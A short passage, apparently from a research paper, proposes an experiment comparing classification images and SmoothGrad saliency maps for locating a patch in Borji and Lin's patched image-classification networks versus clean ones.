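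These tests did not include classification images of the networks. Borji and Lin's patched networks would allow a fairer comparison with SmoothGrad than the average gradient of the loss did. An experimenter could compute a classification image and a SmoothGrad map around the same grey image at the same noise level, then measure how often each map's strongest spot falls on the patch and how often a similar spot appears in clean networks. Repeating the test around patched and unpatched digits would show how much the result depends on the base image.
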